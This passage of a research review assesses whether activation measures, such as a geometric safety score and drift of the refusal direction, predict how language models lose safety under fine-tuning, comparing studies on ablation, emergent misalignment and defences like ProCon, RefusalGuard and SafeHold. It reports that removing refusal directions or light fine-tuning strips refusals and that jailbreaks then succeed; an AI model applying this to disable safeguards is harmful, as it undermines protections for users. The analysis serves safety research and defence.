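| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
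| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Mistral had little safety to begin with and Llama already complied with 30% of the prompts, so Lee and colleagues limit their claim to the five models that started out safe. Among those, Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one below full compliance at 200 examples. It averaged 68% compliance over three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%. Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral reached 100% in all three of their runs, so Gemma's difference at 200 examples is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

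But Gemma complied with every harmful prompt after 10 examples and still did so at 150, before partly recovering at 200. It therefore held out no longer than the others. It was about as fragile as the two larger Qwen models, and Qwen-2.5-3B did very slightly better at 10 examples.

Models often recover some of their safety with further training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data for five passes. Harmful answers generally became more frequent in the first one or two passes and less frequent later, for reasons that are still unclear. If something similar happened to Gemma, the other models might also have recovered with 300 or 400 examples. The score would then have identified the model that recovered soonest, which may not be the most resistant one.

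### What one recovering model can show

With five models, a score with no predictive value would still rank the right model lowest one time in five, or one time in seven if all seven models are counted. Gemma is also the only model of its family in the test, so anything peculiar to it, such as its architecture or training data, would have singled it out just as well.

Tulu's result offers some further support for GFS. Tulu had the highest score of the five models and lost its refusals first, with 80% compliance after five examples. But Tulu is a Llama model, and model family explains the order in which the models lost their refusals at least as well as GFS does. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-7B, yet its compliance rose from 30% to 100% after the same five examples, while theirs barely changed.

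Peak separation alone would not have made the same prediction. Among the five safe models, Gemma has the second-highest peak d, at 3.38, behind Tulu at 3.93. If high separation meant fragility, Gemma should have done badly, and if it meant safety, Tulu should have ranked first. Neither happened, although the differences in d are small. On held-out prompts, Gemma's d was 2.88 and Qwen-2.5-7B's was 2.97, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

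Lee and colleagues attribute Gemma's low score to the cosine term. Gemma's average overlap (cosine) with the refusal direction was 0.33, the highest of the four main models, against 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying each model's peak d by one minus its average cosine gives 2.26 for Gemma and 2.23 for Qwen, which still puts Gemma slightly higher. The rest of the difference must come from how separation and overlap vary across the layers.

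The published scores do not seem to fit the published formula, which adds up $|d|(1-c)$ across layers with weights $\ell/L$. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its weights add up to 16.5. If its score of 1.597 were the weighted sum, $|d|(1-c)$ would average only about 0.10 per unit of weight. With a peak d of 2.44 and an average cosine of 0.16, that would require almost no separation outside a layer or two. The scores make far more sense as weighted averages, with the sum divided by 16.5. Dividing by the number of layers doesn't work, because the weighted average would then have to be about 3.1, which is higher than the peak d.

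Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight affects the ranking because the models differ in depth. Gemma has 42 layers and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28, so their weights add up to 21.5 and 14.5. If the published scores are weighted averages, the formula as printed would give about 28 for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, and Gemma would no longer have the lowest score. The forecast's success would then depend on a division that the formula leaves out. A separate check of the layer weights on eight other models adds to the confusion because its median scores, 7.5 for DPO models and 6.7 for the rest, look like undivided sums.

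The best way to settle the matter would be to fine-tune the three models that score below Gemma in the ranking, none of which Lee and colleagues tested. Mistral-Nemo-12B scores 0.160, about an eighth of Gemma's score, so its safety should withstand fine-tuning far better than Gemma's if it refuses reliably before fine-tuning. The three models they added to the original four all scored higher than Gemma, so testing them could show only that Gemma remained the exception.

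The paper's claims have become more modest. The abstract of the first version, dated 21 June 2026, states that the results "establish GFS as a practical pre-deployment diagnostic". The revised abstract reports that the safe model with the lowest score had the lowest compliance at the largest training size, and recommends such measurements as a complement to refusal tests. The revised abstract describes the evidence fairly, except that it omits Gemma's earlier collapse.

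### Whether the measured directions control refusal

A score based on activations is more convincing if the directions it uses affect the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing one direction at a time from six models and counting refusals on 100 harmful prompts. They tried the leading direction from ordinary PCA, the leading contrastive direction (which GFS uses), the refusal direction and a random direction. An asterisk marks a fall in refusals where the 95% confidence intervals before and after removal do not overlap.

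| Model | No ablation | Ordinary PCA | Contrastive PCA | Refusal direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 2%* | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68%* | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 8%* | 9%* | 13%* | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6%* | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

Removing the contrastive direction detectably weakened refusal in only one model, Mistral-7B-v0.2. In most of the others, GFS measures separation along a direction that this experiment did not link to refusal. Removing the fourth ordinary PCA direction from Llama raised its refusal rate from 14% to 32%.

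Nothing Lee and colleagues removed had a detectable effect on Gemma. They set this result aside because Gemma's refusal rate started near the ceiling, at 96%, and they set aside the result for Mistral-7B-v0.3 because its rate started near the floor, at 4%. Excluding Mistral makes sense because its rate had almost no room to fall, but that reason doesn't apply to Gemma, whose rate could have fallen a long way.

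Other experiments show that Gemma's refusals are not unusually hard to remove, despite this and the model's partial recovery. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), ablating Gemma-2-9B's own refusal direction cut its refusal score on harmful prompts from 0.98 to 0.00. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared Gemma's activations before and after alignment and identified the three directions that accounted for most of the change. Removing them throughout a band of middle layers cut refusals from 99% to 0%, while removing three random directions had no effect.

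The difference probably comes from which layers the interventions acted on. Lee and colleagues removed a direction at the layer where separation peaked, but later layers can write the same information back into the residual stream. Removing the direction throughout a band of layers makes that harder.

Nakamura's results also give a rough comparison of how concentrated refusal is in each model. Removing a single direction within the band was enough to stop Gemma refusing, while Qwen-2.5-7B needed about ten. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 10% of the time after losing twenty, and stopped completely only when he widened the band. Gemma, whose refusal was the most concentrated, was the one that partly recovered in the LoRA test, while Llama, whose refusal was the least concentrated, complied fully after five examples. This is the opposite of what the single-point-of-failure hypothesis predicts. Three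 models are far too few to reject it, especially as Llama was closer to complying before fine-tuning, but the results do suggest that being easy to ablate and being easy to fine-tune are different weaknesses.

### Chat formatting changes the measurements

Taking the difference between a pretrained model's activations and an aligned model's can also mix the effect of alignment with the effect of formatting. People normally use an aligned model with its chat template, but researchers often give the pretrained model plain text because it never learned that template.

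Nakamura measured the size of this error. For each of 200 harmful prompts, he subtracted the pretrained model's activation from the aligned model's and collected the differences in a matrix. He then counted how many directions it takes to account for 95% of the matrix's squared magnitude, which he calls its effective rank. A low effective rank means that alignment moved the activations along only a few directions. He compared several versions of the matrix:

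- The naive version uses the chat template for the aligned model and plain text for the pretrained one.
- The template-controlled version uses the chat template for both.
- The difference-in-differences version starts from the template-controlled one and subtracts the average change on harmless prompts. This leaves the change specific to harmful requests.

Controlling for the template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Formatting therefore accounted for about half or more of the apparent complexity of alignment. The remaining effective rank was between 12 and 17 directions, out of more than 3,500 dimensions.

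Even with matched templates, the cosine between the main direction of change and the refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39, because harmful and harmless prompts shared the largest change. Subtracting the shared part raised the cosine to 0.86 for Gemma, 0.77 for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen. A comparison that skips this step can easily find a direction that reflects instruction-following in general.

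Lee and colleagues avoided the naive mismatch in their main ranking by giving both models unformatted prompts. But the aligned models weren't trained for such prompts, which may explain why Lee's Llama-3.1-8B refused only 14% of harmful prompts before any ablation, while Nakamura's refused 97% with the template.

Formatting also changes which models look well separated. Lee and colleagues remeasured five models with their chat templates:

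| Model | Peak d, plain prompts | Peak d, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.01 | 7.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.72 | 7.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 7.32 |

(The fifth, Mistral-7B-v0.2, is missing from the plain-prompt ranking.) Nous-Hermes, which has the highest GFS of all sixteen models, has the clearest separation of the four without a template and by far the weakest with one. The overlap with the refusal direction also differs greatly between formats. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the leading contrastive direction had an average cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction on plain prompts. With the template, the top five contrastive directions at the peak layer contained the refusal direction almost entirely, with a cosine of 0.99. These are different calculations, so some of the gap is expected, but the model's overlap appears to change from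 low to high when the template is used.

People use these models with the template, so a forecast should probably use it too. Lee and colleagues report template-based scores for eight models, but none of the five in the main comparison is among them, so it is unknown whether Gemma would still score lowest.

Nakamura also gives two reasons for caution about inferring safety from geometry. First, low effective rank is not specific to safety, since differences such as English versus French gave values only two to three times higher. Second, he trained versions of a small artificial network that had the same effective rank relative to the network's width but behaved very differently under ablation. After he removed the top 40 of 128 directions, one version still followed its safety rule every time, while another followed it only 10% of the time. In this network, a single-number summary of the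 geometry did not determine robustness to ablation, but he did not test fine-tuning and explicitly excludes it from his conclusions.

### The same model under different fine-tuning

GFS gives each aligned model a single value, but the damage to safety depends heavily on how the model is later fine-tuned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on several harmless datasets and selected the most accurate version for each. An automated safety classifier flagged 27% of the original model's answers to harmful prompts, compared with 5% for the version trained on yes/no reading questions and 49% for the version trained on multiple-choice science questions. A score computed from the original model alone could not have predicted both outcomes.

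Part of that difference was a measurement error. The model trained on multiple-choice questions had learned to answer nearly everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. The classifier, Llama Guard, labelled many of these letters unsafe, so most of the apparent loss of safety came from the model losing its ability to write sentences.

The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. For models trained on a general instruction dataset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a second classifier that judges only whether the model complied. In the smallest model, the rate of harmful answers fell over the five passes while the compliance rate rose.

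Lee and colleagues used one LoRA recipe, which is normal in this field. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, because of the cost. Earlier studies disagree on whether more passes over the data make a model more or less harmful.

After fine-tuning on 10 examples, six of the seven models complied with every harmful prompt, and the seventh complied with 94% of them. The fine-tuning recipe made nearly every model fail almost at once, so the test couldn't rank them. A lower learning rate might have produced larger differences between the models between 10 and 200 examples, giving GFS a ranking to predict.

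The sample answers from the fine-tuned Gemma are also puzzling. After fine-tuning on either 10 or 200 examples, the model began its replies to three harmful requests with "Sure, here is", the standard opening in the benchmark that supplied the prompts. Ordinary Alpaca answers rarely start that way. Lee and colleagues take the phrase as a sign that the refusal mechanism is gone, but they don't explain how fine-tuning on harmless examples led the model to use it.

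Gemma's reputation for robustness doesn't hold for other fine-tuning either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks in several languages by training them to imitate another model's responses. The training made them more vulnerable, and the increases were disproportionately large in the Gemma family. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the model that Lee and colleagues tested, was the worst affected.

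### Predicting emergent misalignment from earlier activations

A second attempt at forecasting from activations concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, also tends to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations before this fine-tuning predict which questions it will later answer harmfully.

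Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. After training, each model answered every test question 50 or 100 times, and another model graded the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). To make the forecasts, they took each question's activations from before training and measured how far they extended along 150 random directions. They squared those values and fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero to avoid overfitting.

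The forecasts explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores across questions the regression had not seen. The best result came from a model trained on financial advice and tested on 320 harmfulness questions. The typical error for that model was 16 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24 for a forecast that gave every question the average score. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the questions, the forecasts lost their predictive power, so the relationship is not due to chance.

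The regression is better evidence of prediction than the LoRA test of GFS, because it covers hundreds of questions instead of five models. But it only predicts which prompts will produce harmful answers within one fine-tuned model, so a developer can't use it to predict which of two aligned models will keep its safety.

Activations from the pretrained model predicted the scores about as well as those from the aligned model. In the financial-advice experiment with harmfulness questions, the pretrained model's last-token activations explained 46% of the variation in scores, and the aligned model's explained 49%. In two of the six comparisons, the pretrained model's activations did slightly better. Safety training therefore seems to contribute little to the prediction. The regression may mostly reflect each question's topic, since some topics leave more room for a harmful answer than others.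 Predicting the scores from an unrelated model's activations, or from the question text alone, would help test this.

The measured rate of emergent misalignment, which the score is meant to predict, is unstable too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that it depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Training settings matter at least as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment. For models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

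Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on training. The further a model's error on the narrow data fell, the more misaligned it generally became on other questions. Training the same model on insecure code and on financial advice also produced different patterns of harmful answers. They point out that these patterns would have been nearly the same if the original model's activations alone determined the outcome.

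## How far fine-tuning turns the refusal direction

Instead of scoring a model in advance, other researchers follow the refusal direction through fine-tuning and measure how far it turns. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recompute the direction at each layer from saved copies of the model and compare it with the original:

$$\cos\theta_\ell = \hat r_\ell^{\,\text{before}} \cdot \hat r_\ell^{\,\text{after}}$$

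A cosine of 1 means the direction has not moved, and 0 means it has turned by a right angle. Researchers call this turning drift. Du and colleagues found substantial drift in every model they tested and argue that it is one cause of lost safety. Their main evidence is that holding activations in place along the original direction preserved more of the models' safety, though this is not quite the same as stopping the direction from turning.

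### What a turn does to separation

In the earlier worked example, the harmful and harmless means are three standard deviations apart, and the refusal threshold lies halfway between them. Suppose the activations have the same spread in all directions, and fine-tuning rotates the line joining the two means by an angle θ about its midpoint without changing its length. The separation along the old direction is then 3 cos θ standard deviations.

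*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the refusal direction turned by an average of 54.4° in five models fine-tuned on harmful examples. The cosine of that angle is 0.58, so 58% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests would remain along the original direction. Cohen's d would fall from 3 to about 1.75, and AUROC from 0.98 to Φ(1.75/√2), or 0.89.

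| Turn | d along the old direction | AUROC along the old direction | Harmful prompts below the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 20.4° | 2.81 | 0.98 | 8% |
| 54.4° | 1.75 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 72° | 0.93 | 0.74 | 32% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

A new probe trained along the new direction would still give a d of 3 in every row, so measuring separation with a new probe after fine-tuning can't show that the direction has turned, even if the turn is large.

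A turn alone does not seem enough to explain the worst failures. In the last column, even a 90-degree turn puts only half of the harmful prompts below the threshold, whereas the uniform downward shift in the earlier example put 93% of them there. The five fine-tuned models complied with 95% of harmful requests on average. If refusal works roughly as in this example, the models' activations must also have shifted along the old direction, or something later in the model must have failed.

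### Drift in three models

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on harmless data, which consisted of 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. They used LoRA for ten passes over the data.

The refusal direction turned most sharply during the first pass and more slowly afterwards. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the model's errors on the new data are largest at the start, which makes the weight updates larger. In the two Llama models, drift generally increased with depth. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, though the deepest layers also drifted strongly.

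Safety fell sharply at the same time. The researchers tested each model on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The average success rate rose from 6% to 61% for Llama-2, from 6% to 71% for Llama-3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2.

Much of the loss of safety after fine-tuning came from jailbreaks. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), Llama-2's score rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on plain requests from one benchmark and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one hand-written jailbreak.

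These measurements show only that drift in the refusal direction and harmful compliance increased together. Ten passes of training also change other things inside a model, and any of those changes could have weakened refusal. Du and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the drift to see whether safety improved.

### Holding activations in place along the old direction

Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Before training, it records how far the activation at each token of each training answer extends along the original refusal direction. During training, it penalises any change in that number:

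$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\left|\,\hat r_\ell\cdot h_{\ell,j}^{\text{now}} - \hat r_\ell\cdot h_{\ell,j}^{\text{start}}\right|\right]$$

The sums run over layers $\ell$ and answer tokens $j$, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over training examples, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Activations can still move at right angles to the old direction, which leaves the model room to learn the new task.

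A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training improved safety and barely reduced task performance. A strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) improved safety further but made the model worse at reasoning problems. Since most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues also tried applying the strong penalty only during a warm-up period, followed by the usual ten passes without it. The table shows the average attack success rate.

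| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty in warm-up | Warm-up penalty plus safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in all of these runs. The cosines were also closer to 1 with the penalty, and the version with safety data moved them the most.

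The last column is weaker evidence about the penalty because the 1,000 added safety examples help by themselves. For Llama-2, they cut attack success from 61.2% to 35.3% without the penalty. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the other two models.

The warm-up penalty's effect lasted after the researchers removed it. After ten ordinary passes without the penalty, the models still kept more of their safety than models with a light penalty throughout. Keeping a very light penalty on after the warm-up changed attack success by only about three percentage points in either direction. Early fine-tuning therefore seems to matter disproportionately. The length of warm-up needed ranged from about four passes for the Llama models to about sixteen for Qwen2. Du and colleagues guess that Qwen2 needed more because its initial safety was weaker.

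Penalising only the last layer helped much less than penalising all layers. For Llama-2, attack success was 48.3% with the last-layer penalty and 28.8% with the all-layer penalty. For Llama-3, the last-layer penalty made almost no difference, with attack success at 69.7%.

The method was also less effective when the fine-tuning data contained 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 67.1% of the time with no penalty, 56.0% with the light penalty and 39.8% with the warm-up. On plain harmful requests from one benchmark, the light penalty did not help. Average harmfulness was 3.58 with it and 3.42 without it.

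### What the penalty does and doesn't isolate

ProCon is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of causation than observing that drift and compliance rise together. But it acts directly on how far the training examples extend along the old direction, and only indirectly on the direction itself.

The angle alone doesn't determine how much of the original signal is left. Suppose the penalty works perfectly and also keeps the test prompts in place along the old direction, so the harmful and harmless means stay 3 apart on that axis. Fine-tuning can still add a gap of 4 between them at right angles to it. The line joining the means then turns by 53° (tan 53° ≈ 4/3), but d along the old direction is still 3 and the old threshold works as well as before. In the first example, the angle was nearly the same, but d fell to 1.75.

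The penalty also limits the uniform shift that can disable refusal without turning the refusal direction. If that shift causes most of the loss of safety, ProCon would improve safety by preventing it, and the smaller drift would be a side effect. Separating the effects of shift and drift would require an experiment that allows one and prevents the other. Du and colleagues plot the cosines as curves without giving their values, which makes it hard to check whether the models with the largest reduction in drift gained the most safety.

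It is also unclear whether the penalty has to target the refusal direction. ProCon's experiments don't include an equally strong penalty along a random direction, which would show how much of the benefit comes from restricting the model's movement in general. One competing method, SWAT, doesn't use the refusal direction. It first trains only the parts of the model that can be changed with little harm to safety. On Llama-3, SWAT held attack success to 31.4%, compared with 37.9% for ProCon with the warm-up, but it did worse than ProCon on the other two models.

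### Drift of a whole refusal subspace

If refusal depends on several directions, following one of them could miss part of the change. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore track a refusal subspace with several dimensions, based on the idea of a cone of refusal directions. They compare the original subspace with one recomputed after fine-tuning:

$$\text{Drift}(B_0,B_t) = 1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*$$

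The columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are each a set of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, spanning the old and new subspaces respectively. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. To find those angles, we pair the two closest directions, one from each subspace, then repeat among the directions perpendicular to those already paired. Drift is one minus the average cosine, so it is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones.

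In a 1,000-step run on Llama-3.1-8B, drift rose steadily from 0 to 0.31 and harmful compliance from 7% to 41%. A drift of 0.31 corresponds to a turn of about 46° if all the principal angles are equal. The activations for harmful prompts also lost 32% of their original extent within the old subspace, so they had weakened along the old directions as well as changed orientation. Drift was greatest around layer 16 of 32 (0.31) and smaller at layers 8 and 24 (0.21 and 0.22), whereas Du and colleagues found that it increased steadily with depth in Llama models.

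RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small edits to its activations, an existing technique called ReFT. It adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies inside the refusal subspace. Asif and Amiri varied the strength of this penalty on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Penalty strength | Drift | Harmful compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
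| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

These results are the strongest published evidence that drift and safety are linked. Harmful compliance falls with each increase in the penalty, and the relationship between drift and compliance is almost the same as during ordinary training. For example, compliance was 17% partway through the unpenalised run, when drift was 0.13, and also 17% when a penalty held drift to 0.15. Low drift seems to have much the same effect whether it comes from short training or a strong penalty. However, the results come from one model, and the penalty has the same ambiguity as ProCon's. It holds activations in place within the old subspace, which can preserve refusal whether or not the new subspace has turned.

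RefusalGuard also kept compliance with harmful prompts low after harmless fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with each method. Across three benchmarks, the model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful prompts after LoRA training and 4% to 5% after RefusalGuard training. Accuracy on the medical questions was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard. The two methods differ in both training technique and penalty, so the sweep of penalty strengths is a fairer test of the penalty.

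The results after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples are harder to believe. On one benchmark, RefusalGuard's Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful prompts, yet 21% of its answers received the top or nearly the top harmfulness grade. Across both main models and all three benchmarks, that share was between 21% and 35%, although compliance never exceeded 3%. A proper refusal can't be that harmful, so either the grades are unreliable or some answers counted as refusals went on to give the harmful information.

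### Training the refusals and leaving the direction alone

Tian and colleagues found many answers that began as refusals but then gave harmful content. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples, then grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal. The model gave such answers to 83 of the 110 requests, including 22 of the 32 for which that probability was above 0.9.

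Their defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the model on the whole refusal. During fine-tuning, it adds eight fixed harmful prompts and applies two extra objectives to them. One keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer close to those of the aligned model, and the other trains the model to complete a standard refusal. Neither objective uses a direction in activation space.

Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning each with LoRA for two passes over 300 harmful examples. They then computed what they call a harmfulness direction from 48 harmful and 48 harmless cybersecurity requests and measured the angle between it and the aligned model's direction.

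| Measure | Aligned models | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned with SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn of the direction | 0° | 54.4° | 20.4° |
| Probability of opening with a refusal (range) | 0.52–0.92 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.34–0.77 |
| Average compliance with harmful coding requests | 52% | 95% | 23% |

The effect on the refusal direction was largest in two Llama models. Fine-tuning turned the direction by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B and 69° in Llama-3.1-8B without the defence, and by 26° and 25° with it.

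In ProCon, Du and colleagues constrained activations and found safer behaviour. In SafeHold, Tian and colleagues instead trained models to behave more safely and found that the refusal direction turned less. The SafeHold result shows that a small turn can result from continued refusal, so it can't establish that the small turn preserved the refusals. The two results are compatible, since training may well change the direction and the behaviour together.

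Models defended with SafeHold complied with far fewer harmful coding requests than the aligned models they started from, even though their refusal directions had turned by 20° and they were less likely to open with a refusal. Some of the movement during fine-tuning was evidently compatible with better safety.

Tian and colleagues also trained new probes on three of the undefended models, and these probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers. One of these models was Llama-3.1-8B, whose direction had turned by 69° and which complied with 97% of the harmful requests on one benchmark. Fine-tuning had moved the distinction elsewhere in activation space without erasing it.

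### Do activations return to the pretrained model?

If fine-tuning undoes safety training, the activations might drift back towards those of the pretrained model. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this explains emergent misalignment, in which harmful tendencies that safety training had suppressed return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: pretrained, aligned, and fine-tuned on code with security flaws.

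For each layer, he computed an "alignment direction" by subtracting the pretrained model's average activation on the insecure code from the aligned model's. Along this direction, the fine-tuned model lay close to the aligned model in the early layers but moved gradually back towards the pretrained model in deeper layers. Its outputs also resembled the pretrained model's, in that both models gave a sample harmful answer a much higher probability than the aligned model did.

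This is suggestive, but a position along one direction is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model has moved back toward the pretrained one. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with the pretrained model at (0, 0), the aligned model at (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model at (4, 30). The fine-tuned model would have gone 60% of the way back along the first axis, but it would be about 30 units from both of the others. To show a real return, a study would also need to find that the total distance to the pretrained model had shrunk.

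Another difficulty is that Giordani measured activations on the same kind of insecure code that the fine-tuned model had learned to write. The pretrained and fine-tuned models may resemble each other on such code partly because both assign it a higher probability than the aligned model does. Measuring activations on ordinary harmful requests would better test whether fine-tuning had undone the safety training.

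The alignment direction, which is the main change between a pretrained and an aligned model, also differs from the refusal direction. Nakamura's measurements showed that the two overlap only modestly, because harmless prompts share much of the change. Moving a model back along the alignment direction could therefore leave the refusal direction largely where it was.

### More drift without less safety

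The size of the drift doesn't always match the loss of safety. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B in two runs of 500 steps each. One run used ordinary chatbot conversations. The other used R2D2, a form of adversarial training that also teaches the model to refuse jailbreaks and keeps updating those jailbreaks as the model changes.

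Lan and colleagues measured how far a three-dimensional subspace drifted during training, using the largest principal angle between the subspace at an early reference point and at the end of each run. The angle was 53.3° for ordinary training and 42.6° for adversarial training. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 57.8% of the time against the model with ordinary training and 25.0% of the time against the adversarially trained one. They conclude that the size of the drift does not by itself explain robustness.

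Taken alone, those final figures fit the drift explanation quite well, because the model that drifted more was the less safe one. They count against the idea that a larger turn makes a model more robust, which is a different claim. The stronger counterexample comes from comparing each run with its own starting point:

| Training | Largest angle at step 500 | Jailbreak success at the reference point | Jailbreak success at step 500 |
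|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3° | 64.0% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial | 42.6° | 0% | 25.0% |

The refusal direction turned further in the ordinary run than in the adversarial run, yet the model became slightly safer in the ordinary run and lost much of its resistance in the adversarial one. However, the model in the ordinary run had little safety to lose, since nearly two thirds of the jailbreaks already worked. The runs also use different reference points, step 5 for ordinary training and step 30 for adversarial training. These results come from one model and one run of each kind, so they are more a reason to be cautious about relying on the angle than a reason to reject its link to the loss of safety.

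The way Lan and colleagues measured the angle adds to the uncertainty. They collected the differences between harmful and harmless requests at many layers and token positions, then extracted the three main directions. In both runs, the first direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared magnitude. The other two together accounted for at most 5%, but either could have produced the largest angle, so the main direction may have turned much less than 53° or 43°.

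The training objective affected the model's behavior as well as the angle of the refusal direction. Early in adversarial training, the model resisted all the jailbreaks but also refused every safe prompt in a test of excessive refusal. By step 500, it refused only 23% of the safe prompts, but jailbreaks rewritten for that version of the model succeeded 61% of the time.

The direction that Lan and colleagues judged best for controlling refusal without disrupting ordinary answers moved from around layer 24 to layer 0. In the ordinary run, it had moved to an early layer by step 50. The number of dimensions hardly changed in either run. A measurement at one fixed layer could miss this move or make it look as if the direction had turned.

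The effect of removing the direction also changed. In the 2024 ablation experiments, removing the refusal direction made models comply. When Lan and colleagues removed their selected direction from the adversarially trained model at step 500, jailbreak success fell from 25% to 0.3%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 23% to 36%. The angle between two directions is weak evidence about safety if the directions have different effects.

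### Whether drift can be known before fine-tuning

Drift can be measured only by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, and it depends on the fine-tuning data and settings. A useful forecast would have to predict the drift that a particular dataset will cause.

Asif and Amiri calculate one quantity that might do this. They estimate how the next training step would change the activations on harmful prompts, and measure what share of that change lies inside the refusal subspace:

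$$\text{Interference} = \frac{\lVert B_0B_0^\top \Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the estimated change in the activation. A developer could do this calculation before changing the model, because it requires only the aligned model, some harmful prompts and the planned training objective. In Llama-3.1-8B, interference was 0.12 at the start. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have about 0.03 of its length inside a four-dimensional subspace, so the first step pointed towards the refusal subspace more than expected by chance. Interference rose to 0.46 by the end of ordinary training.

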